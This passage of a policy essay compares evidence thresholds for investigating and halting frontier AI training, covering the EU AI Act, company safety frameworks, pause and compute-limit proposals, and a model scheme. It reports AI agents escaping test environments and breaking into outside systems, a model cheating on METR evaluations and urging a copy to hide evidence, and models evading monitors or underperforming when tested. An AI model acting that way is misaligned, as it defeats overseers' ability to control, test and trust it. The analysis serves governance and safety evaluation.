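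A gap in the evidence can thus be enough to start an evaluation. The AI Act sets no standard that the information must meet first, so Matthew Cross's objection to the Gaza flotilla ruling, that a lack of information cannot be a reason to investigate, does not apply here.

### Mitigation has a threshold and withdrawal does not

Under Article 93, the Commission may request three kinds of measures from a developer "where necessary and appropriate": steps to comply with certain duties under the Act, mitigation of a risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model.

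Article 93 states a level of evidence only for mitigation. An evaluation must have "given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Act does not define this phrase. "Serious" presumably describes how bad the harm would be, and "substantiated" means that evidence supports the concern. A substantiated concern can still be mistaken, so the phrase probably requires less than proof that the risk is real. Article 93 does not require an evaluation or any particular level of concern for a withdrawal.

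An invented example shows how the steps could build on each other. University researchers report that in three attempts, a model on sale in Europe gave amateurs workable instructions for making a toxin. The panel considers this reason to suspect a concrete risk and alerts the AI Office, which asks the developer for its own test results. The developer sends a two-page summary. The office finds this insufficient and appoints experts, who obtain workable instructions in 40 of 50 attempts. The Commission now has a serious and substantiated concern and asks the developer to add a filter that blocks such answers. If the filter fails, the Commission asks the developer to withdraw the model.

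But article 93 does not oblige the Commission to go through all these steps. Read literally, it requires an evaluation before the Commission can request the filter, but allows the Commission to request the withdrawal straight after the university's report. The drafters can hardly have intended this. The words "necessary and appropriate" and the general principle of proportionality in EU law both support a stricter reading, because a withdrawal is not necessary when a filter would be enough. A court might well require at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for mitigation. But developers cannot learn from the Act in advance how much evidence that would be.

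Article 93 also allows something close to a settlement. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer commits to reducing a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. A developer that ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

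Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern a model's availability on the market, and article 93 does not mention stopping a training run.

### Four months of requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One of the two sets went to more than 30 companies and concerned training data and copyright. The other covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models already on the market.

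Two incidents that summer led to more pointed questions. An OpenAI agent, an AI program that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. If the report is right, the office followed its own guidance by making formal requests after the informal approach fell short.

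On 6 November the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked complete information. It had learnt of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their agents were doing.

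In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explains that requests for information always come first and that the Commission can also open investigations. On her account, the requests are closer to one of the Prosecutor's preliminary examinations than to an investigation, except that the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer. Earlier news reports, including Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, had described the requests as an investigation.

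The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no alert, model evaluation or request for measures. Almost four months after the Commission's powers began, it had publicly used only the lightest of them. But etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and the AI Office has sought experts' advice on embedded evaluations.

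Nobody disputes that the agents broke into other organisations' systems, so weak evidence does not explain why the Commission has gone no further. The Commission lacks details that only the companies have, and it faces a legal question. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing, because it exempts research. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the office would not apply the rules to the testing phase. But the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official thought had happened with Hugging Face.

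Judge Kaul's dissent over Kenya was also about a legal definition, not the strength of the evidence. If the lawyers are right about the AI Act, the Commission could not act against a model in training while it stayed in the laboratory, even with overwhelming evidence that the model was dangerous.

### OpenAI and the Critical level

A developer can stop its own work at any time, and some have committed in advance to doing so. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in fields such as cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automatically finding and exploiting useful security flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and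 carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Models rated High need adequate safeguards before release. Models rated Critical also need them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

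On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first Critical model and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

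"Could not rule out" is a lower threshold than any of the Court's four. The Court needs some facts even to open an investigation, but a complete lack of evidence would meet this threshold, because a company cannot rule out a capability it has never tested for. The burden of proof is also reversed, since doubt about Astra led to restrictions on it in August, whereas doubt about guilt helps the accused at the Court.

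The designation on 1 September was a stronger finding, but it did not lead to a stronger halt. OpenAI started the release that same week. Under the framework, the company may continue with a Critical model once it judges the safeguards to be good enough, so a stronger finding of danger can come with a wider release if the safeguards have improved in the meantime.

That may be sensible for a product, since what matters is the risk that remains after the safeguards. The weakness is that OpenAI judged both how dangerous its own model was and, within a month, whether the safeguards were adequate. The Court, by contrast, doesn't let judges who handled a case before trial sit on the trial itself.

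### Anthropic and its competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to take much the same approach as OpenAI's announcement of 7 August. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold of dangerous capability unless it could show otherwise. On that basis, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, without having established that the model needed them.

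Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a thorough rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safeguards and regular Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose. It also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

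Whether Anthropic pauses now depends partly on whether it is well ahead of its competitors, which has nothing to do with how dangerous its model is. The same test results could therefore lead to a pause one month and not the next. The extra condition for an arrest warrant, by contrast, concerns the suspect.

The rule that acting makes sense if the probability of danger exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*) offers some defence of the change. Here *F* is the harm from an unnecessary halt, and *M* is the harm that halting a dangerous run would prevent. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, a halt makes sense above a probability of 0.10. If a rival is about to train a similar model with no better safeguards, halting might prevent only a tenth of the harm. *M* then falls to 0.9, and the threshold rises to 1 / 1.9, or about 0.53.

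But this reasoning depends on the company's own estimate of what its rivals will do, and every developer can use it at once. If three developers each refuse to stop because they expect the other two to continue, none stops, however strong the evidence becomes. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

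### Stopping together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an answer to this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after they had analysed the capability and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who would test everyone's models, and a legal duty to pause. They also warned that competitors who agree to pause together might violate antitrust law.

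The trigger in this scheme is a failed test, which is clearer than "serious and substantiated concern", but tests can be wrong too. A model may fail because the task was badly designed, or pass because the testers did not find the right way to prompt it. As outlined, the scheme has no separate standard for how sure evaluators must be that a failure reveals a real danger.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of controls that would block training runs above a set amount of computing power. The paper rejects dangerous-capability tests as the main trigger because they cannot detect failures that nobody has thought of. It mentions that regulatory proposals often cite a figure of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. An expert panel would revise the limit as developers learn to do more with less computing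 power, and could use broad capability tests to help choose the new figure.

Enforcing such a limit requires proof that a run is too large, not that the model is dangerous, much as police can ticket a speeding driver without showing that the driver was about to hit someone. But the limit will stop some harmless runs and miss dangerous ones that need less computing power.

Some of the proposed controls would not require anyone to make a finding. For example, a chip with a tamper-proof cap would stop working at the limit. Other controls, such as seizing chips or fining a data centre, apply only after regulators decide that a violation has occurred. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain what to measure for their trigger, but do not say how sure a regulator must be that a run has exceeded the limit.

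The most far-reaching of the three proposals comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

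The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and they consider setting it too high much worse than setting it too low. Uncertainty was also an argument for OpenAI's pause on 7 August.

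They would also restrict research on better training methods. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after about fifteen months developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the computing limit.

Monitoring would make ordinary breaches fairly easy to prove. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and allow clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) only in monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips at first. They would treat an unfamiliar training method in an approved run as evidence of forbidden research.

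Hidden projects are harder to judge. Suppose a building registered as an aluminium plant draws a suspicious amount of electricity, and a former employee claims it is full of AI chips. The employee may be telling the truth or lying about an ordinary factory. The coalition could investigate using intelligence reports, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, but at some point it would have to decide whether it knew enough to act.

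The main text of the proposal does not name a standard of proof for that decision, though the articles of the agreement are in an appendix. If someone "is found to be working towards" superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and countries could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. How far they go would depend on "the nature of the developments", which suggests the response rises with the danger and not necessarily with the evidence. The parties are also supposed to be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", but two governments that distrust each other could require very different amounts of evidence.

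Scher and colleagues propose introducing the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. But the stages would advance as political will grew, so better evidence would lead to the next one only if it persuaded governments.

In the table, the AI Act rows describe law in force, the OpenAI and Anthropic rows describe the companies' own policies and decisions, and the remaining rows describe proposals.

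| Arrangement | Finding required | How sure the decision-maker must be | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: alert | A model poses a concrete risk or meets the systemic-risk criteria | "Reason to suspect" | Scientific panel | The Commission may use its powers |
| AI Act: information request | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Not stated | Commission | The developer must answer |
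| AI Act: evaluation | Information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | Not stated | AI Office, after consulting the member states' board | Experts test the model |
| AI Act: mitigation | An evaluation points to a systemic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" | Commission | Request to reduce the risk |
| AI Act: restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Not stated | Commission | Request to limit the model's availability or take it off the market |
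| OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Astra may reach the Critical cyber level | Unable to rule it out | OpenAI | Pause on work that misses the new security requirements |
| OpenAI, 1 September 2026 | Astra is at the Critical cyber level | OpenAI's own judgement | OpenAI | Full cyber capabilities only for a small group |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Inadequate safeguards, and a significant lead over competitors | Anthropic's own judgement | Anthropic | Possible pause in development |
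| Coordinated pausing (2023) | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | No standard beyond the test result | Developers, an auditor or a regulator, depending on the version | Several developers pause related work |
| Compute Pause Button (2025) | A training run exceeds a compute limit | Not stated with the trigger | Regulators, or the chip itself | The run stops, or the regulator seizes chips or imposes fines |
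| Draft agreement on superintelligence (2025): large runs | A run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP | A measured limit | The coalition | Prohibition |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence (2025): hidden projects | Someone is working towards superintelligence | Not stated in the main text | Coalition members | Diplomacy and sanctions, then possible disruption |

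## What would rising thresholds from inquiry to halt look like for AI training?

Few existing rules and proposals for dangerous AI specify how convincing the evidence must be. A scheme modelled on the Court's thresholds could specify this at every stage. The scheme below illustrates how the parts might fit together. No government or company uses it, and its deadlines are guesses.

Suppose a law lets a regulator act if a training run exceeded a compute limit, a system has a dangerous capability on a published list, or a developer concealed something it had to disclose. The regulator's staff investigate, and a standing panel of judges and technical experts decides on the harsher measures.

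| | Inquiry | Compulsory access and testing | Provisional restriction | Lasting halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it allows | Written questions, and an order to keep logs and saved copies of the model | Inspectors on site, and tests by outside experts | A pause, or something narrower, such as cutting the system off from the internet | Training stops until the developer shows that it can continue safely |
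| Object of proof | Some run or developer met one of the conditions | A particular run or developer met a particular condition | The same, and carrying on while the evidence is incomplete would risk serious harm | The condition is met, and none of the developer's safeguards makes the run acceptably safe |
| Threshold | Reasonable basis: specific facts that reasonably support the claim | Reasonable grounds: the claim is one reasonable conclusion from the evidence | Substantial grounds: concrete evidence and a clear line of reasoning | Clear and convincing evidence |
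| Who decides | The regulator's head of investigations | One panel member, within 2 days | Three panel members, within 5 days | Five other panel members, before the restriction expires |
| Developer's right to reply | Written answers within 5 days | Written objections before the order, or afterwards if evidence might disappear | A hearing, with its own tests and experts; in an emergency, within 3 days after the order | A full hearing, with witnesses |
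| Time limit | 30 days | Access within 24 hours, tests finished within 21 days | 30 days, renewable once | None, but the panel reconsiders every six months |
| Review | The panel sees a list of open inquiries | Three panel members may cancel the order | Appeal to other panel members, decided within a week | Appeal to a court |

The regulator bears the burden of proof at all four stages. It cannot disprove every imaginable safeguard, so at the last stage the developer names the ones it would use and the regulator must show why they are not enough. Once a lasting halt is in force, the burden shifts to the developer. To resume the run, it must present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe.

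The first three thresholds follow the Court's decisions. The fourth comes from American law, and one could argue that a halt should need more proof than that, or less. The five members who decide on a lasting halt take no part in the provisional restriction, just as the Court keeps pre-trial judges off the trial. The regulator may start at any stage whose threshold the evidence already meets. For example, if a developer's own test report describes a listed capability, the regulator can skip the 30-day stage for determining whether there is something to investigate.

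Some of these powers resemble ones in the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues attach to their proposal. Its technical body could pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring indicated "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause would last until that body thought it safe to continue. The clause doesn't provide for a hearing or an end date. The draft also hardly raises the standard of proof as the response gets harsher. Inspecting a suspected site requires "credible information", while sabotage or a military strike requires "credible evidence", although such actions must also be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

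### Three objects of proof

Exceeding a compute limit resembles a past crime because investigators can establish from the chips' logs whether a run used more than the permitted number of operations. The rules still have to define how to count operations. The draft treaty, for example, uses the higher of two totals, one counted in a standard number format and the other in the format the developer used.

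In a hypothetical case, the limit is 10²⁵ operations, and electricity records show that a cluster equivalent to 20,000 H100 chips ran for 15 days. At full speed, the cluster could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Real training runs never reach full speed, and if this one ran at 30 to 50 per cent of it, the total was between 0.8 and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The electricity records therefore give reasonable grounds to demand the logs, but they can't prove a violation.

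This assumes that the regulator knows the cluster exists. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a hidden facility can be before current methods miss it. They put the limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size draws some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling. If the owner is actively hiding the site, the regulator cannot rule out even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 limit is an estimate from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it suggests that the first evidence of small or hidden sites will often come from a whistleblower, as it did in the hypothetical aluminium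 plant.

A dangerous capability is harder to classify because the phrase covers several kinds of claim. "The model broke into the test network on Tuesday" is a claim about the past. "The model can break into networks like this one" is a claim about the present, which testers infer from a sample of attempts. "Somebody will use it to shut down a hospital" and "the model will be able to break into networks when training finishes" are predictions. A regulator who wants to stop a training run before it produces a dangerous system needs the second kind of prediction. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a model will be able to do.

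The Court has little experience with predictions of this kind. It comes closest when it decides whether an arrest is necessary. At trial, the judges never have to decide what the accused will do next. In the scheme, the panel first has to make predictions when it considers a provisional restriction, because it must consider what might happen while it waits. It has to make them again when it decides on a lasting halt.

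Concealment is the closest to an ordinary crime, since it concerns what people did and usually what they knew. If logs vanished the night after the regulator's questions arrived, someone may have deleted them on purpose. If the company's servers erase all logs after 30 days, the deletion was probably routine. Either way, the missing logs are weak evidence about the model. A developer may hide a harmless run to protect a trade secret, or report a dangerous one honestly. Proof of concealment can justify fines and closer inspection, but a lasting halt would also need evidence about the run itself.

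The draft treaty requires its parties to assume that any unauthorised project that breaks the training limits aims to create superintelligence. This spares them from proving a secretive government's intent, which they might never be able to do. But it also treats a university that miscounted its operations as if it were trying to build something that could destroy humanity. A fairer rule would let the project rebut the assumption by opening its records.

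### GPT-5.6 Sol and a trigger at 40 hours

A real evaluation shows how such a scheme would handle ambiguous results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human would need, not how long the model runs.

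In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted such attempts.

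| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success treats stealing the answer as equal to working it out. Excluding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a high estimate.

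Suppose the list of dangerous capabilities included a time horizon above 40 hours, on the theory that a model able to do a week's work alone might speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. On METR's usual method, 40 hours is at the top of the interval. If the cheating attempts are left out, 40 hours is well below the best estimate. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters more than the statistical noise within the first interval.

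This evidence is enough for an inquiry, because it is specific and on one reasonable reading the model is over the limit. It is also enough for compulsory access and testing, because the al-Bashir appeal ruling allows an arrest even if the evidence also supports another reasonable conclusion, and a round of tests is a much smaller burden than detention.

A provisional restriction would need more, because the regulator would have to explain why the higher estimates are better than the lower one, and METR itself does not claim that. Judging by other test scores that OpenAI had shared and by the long-term trend, METR thought the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of existing models, and it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research. A panel that restricted the model based on the 71-hour figure would have to ignore all this. The evidence falls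 further short of the standard for a lasting halt.

The regulator could not treat the model's concealment as evidence that the developer had concealed anything. The model had cheated and hidden misbehaviour, and METR mentions attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence, but OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents and the company had reported them to METR.

A further test could settle whether the model's time horizon is above 40 hours. Testers would first repair the environments, move answers and hidden tests off any machine the model can reach, and state the rules more plainly, since METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect cheating. They would then give the model 30 new tasks that each take a human expert about 40 hours. If it solves more than half of such tasks, its horizon is above 40 hours.

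With only 30 attempts, luck could affect the result. A model with a true success rate of one half would succeed 21 or more times only about 2 per cent of the time. The panel could therefore announce in advance that 21 successes meet the condition and that nine or fewer end the case. For anything in between, the regulator could pay for a second set of tasks or drop the case. Cheating would count as failure in this test, but the panel would hear about it separately, because the ability to break out of test environments could itself be dangerous.

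Timing the human experts would take at least 1,200 hours of their work, so the tasks must exist before anyone needs them. METR's testing also came too late to halt the training run, because the model was already finished. To stop a run in progress, the testers would need access to copies saved during training.

Even a clear result above 40 hours would not prove that the model is dangerous. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's measure greatly overstates the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the length of real tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. That length grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

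METR's newer tests partly support him. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated set in November, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, for example, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon of 40 hours on tasks that a computer can mark is therefore a better reason to test for specific dangers than to halt.

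The trigger would also have become outdated quickly. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months. If that is right, a limit set above the leading models' abilities in June would have applied to them by November. The regulator would then have to keep investigating models like those already on the market or raise the limit, and should raise it only if the earlier models have proved safe enough.

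### When the developer holds the evidence

A regulator depends on developers for most of the information it needs, including training logs, internal test scores and incident reports. Outside testers currently get this material by agreement. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

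A second evaluation concerned a trigger threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said its models had not reached it. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from the resulting report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already.

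Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. If progress doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, a simple calculation gives AI alone a speed-up of 1.8, just under the threshold, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be well above or below the threshold. The public also can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster, which is a reasonable ground for withholding the evidence from the public but not from a regulator.

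In the illustrative scheme, developers would have to show the panel everything relevant, and the panel would publish its reasons with the secrets removed. Inspectors could read the most sensitive material on site. Under the draft treaty, too, inspectors may examine training code and data but may not take storage devices out of the building. If a developer does not give them enough access, they may refuse to let the training run go ahead.

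If a developer still withholds evidence, the panel could draw an adverse inference, which means presuming that the evidence would have hurt the developer's case. For example, if the owner of the 20,000 chips refused to hand over the logs, the panel could assume that the chips ran at 50 per cent of full speed, the top of the plausible range, and find that the run exceeded the limit.

The Court cannot use an accused person's silence this way. The argument for allowing it here is that a company with a regulated training run is not facing prison, and has duties to keep records and answer questions. But the panel may draw the inference only if it ordered the developer to produce the evidence and the developer was able to do so. The inference should cover only what the missing evidence would have shown, so a refusal to provide logs could not establish that the model can design a virus. It also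 shouldn't be the only basis for a lasting halt, since companies sometimes refuse because a government has classified the material or a customer's contract forbids disclosure.

### Systems that behave differently under test

A model may notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

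Outside testers disagreed about the same model's knowledge of biological threats. OpenAI's results on one group of tests fell slightly, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio had mixed results. thezvi's best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and held back. That is possible, but the testers may also have used different tasks or prompts.

For a trigger finding, a high score is strong evidence of a capability, because a model that designs a working attack without cheating is able to do so, whatever it believed about the test. A model that fails may lack the ability or may not have used it, so a low score is weak evidence of safety.

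But a regulator could abuse this reasoning. If a failed test could mean either that the model is safe or that it is hiding an ability, the regulator can keep any inquiry open forever. The panel should therefore accept a claim of hidden ability only with specific evidence, such as written reasoning in which the model discusses failing on purpose, or records of ordinary use in which it did what it had failed to do in the test. Testers could also train a copy of the model on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps.

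METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol raises a similar difficulty. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. The argument makes sense, but a developer could complain that both good and bad behaviour count against it. METR's answer is to examine the monitoring as well as the model, which requires deep access to internal systems. A panel could, for instance, have testers plant known misbehaviour in the developer's systems and count how often the monitors catch it.

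The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 with software adapted to it, and 62.7 per cent with neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Neutral software is fairer for ranking companies. For a danger trigger, testers should use the best software that the developer or a determined user could get, because the result would reflect what the model can do in practice. The rules would have to specify which software to use before the test, or each side would choose the software that suits it.

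### Deciding within months

The Duterte case took more than five years to get from an authorised investigation to the opening of the trial. At that pace, a regulator would be ruling on models no longer in use. In the illustrative scheme, a case that used every available day would take 118 days from the opening of the inquiry to a decision on a lasting halt. By the figure Faisal reports, the time horizons of leading models double in about the same time. That is still slow, but the provisional restriction would begin by day 58, or much earlier if the evidence allowed the regulator to skip a stage.

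Short deadlines are common in arms control. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must answer a request for clarification within ten days. Scher and colleagues would cut this to five, with an acknowledgement within 36 hours, and would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the order. The head of their technical body could also lower a compute limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The provisional restriction in the scheme would likewise end if the regulator couldn't prove its case in time.

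The 21 days for testing are the least realistic part, given that METR needed 11 weeks at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. But METR was studying a broad question about the pace of research, while inspectors making a trigger finding would only have to determine whether one condition is met. It would also help if they knew the developer's systems before any suspicion arose. The clock should stop whenever the developer is late with evidence, so that it has no incentive to stall, but if the regulator is late, the case should still end on schedule.

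A standing panel saves the months it would take to appoint experts and teach them the technology. But few people have the necessary knowledge, and many of them have worked for the developers or hope to. Fixed terms and a ban on joining those companies soon afterwards would reduce conflicts of interest but would make the posts harder to fill.

Deadlines do little to stop a hidden training run. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty, in about three days. A thousand H100s, too few for satellites to identify reliably, need about a month. The panel would have to order the power off at such a site as soon as it had substantial grounds, and give the owner a hearing within the next three days. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse how to detect a violation but leave open what should trigger the response.

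## Should a halt require the strongest proof?

The illustrative scheme requires clear and convincing evidence for a lasting halt, a standard that American judges put at about 75 per cent. A developer that could lose a year's work might want proof closer to that needed for a criminal conviction. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody would think 75 per cent far too high.

### The cost of a mistaken halt

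The Court requires the most proof for its harshest measure because a wrongful conviction does more harm than a wrongful arrest. A mistaken halt to AI development can also do a lot of harm. Some of the arguments that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would support a high standard of proof, though he doesn't propose a standard himself. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the technology has great benefits. He is more open to halting individual training runs. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants the authorities to be able to block a run that poses unacceptable risks, as long as they follow clear procedures.

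Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month halt that applied only to American developers would erase almost half of that lead.

A weak standard would also make it easy for states to use halts against rivals. The United States and Russia accuse each other of violating the ban on biological weapons. If an accusation were enough to stop the other side's training runs, both governments would have a reason to make one. Finke adds that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs.

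But requiring strong proof for a halt may do little to keep states from leaving. The Philippines announced in March 2018 that it was leaving the Court, five weeks after the Prosecutor opened a preliminary examination, which requires no particular level of proof. President Duterte objected long before anyone sought his arrest. A government that objected to AI inspections in the same way would leave at the inquiry stage, whatever proof a halt required.

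The comparison with prison is also imperfect, because a developer can save its half-trained model and resume later, while a wrongly convicted person can't get the lost years back. The developer can't recover its lead over competitors, though, and a small company might not survive the wait. The harm depends on how long the halt lasts and how many developers it covers. Anthropic has voluntarily delayed its next model by at least six weeks, while the worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. The argument for requiring the strongest proof is much better for a halt of years than for one of weeks.

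### The cost of waiting

Scher and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, halting too late. If a training run could produce a system that nobody can control, conclusive proof might come only with the disaster. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction "unacceptable", and point out that nuclear regulators require strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

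Some politicians want a ban that would not depend on evidence about a particular system. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would outlaw superintelligence permanently.

The error-cost rule, under which a halt makes sense when the probability of danger exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), shows why the two camps disagree. Suppose a regulator is considering a three-month halt that would prevent any catastrophe the run might cause. All the figures in the table are invented, though $120 trillion is roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

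| | Sceptical estimate | Worried estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the halt | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Cost of a catastrophe | $120 trillion | $120 trillion |
| Chance that a dangerous run causes one if it continues | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected damage if a dangerous run continues | $15 billion | $1,200 billion |
| Probability of danger above which the halt makes sense | 80% | 1% |

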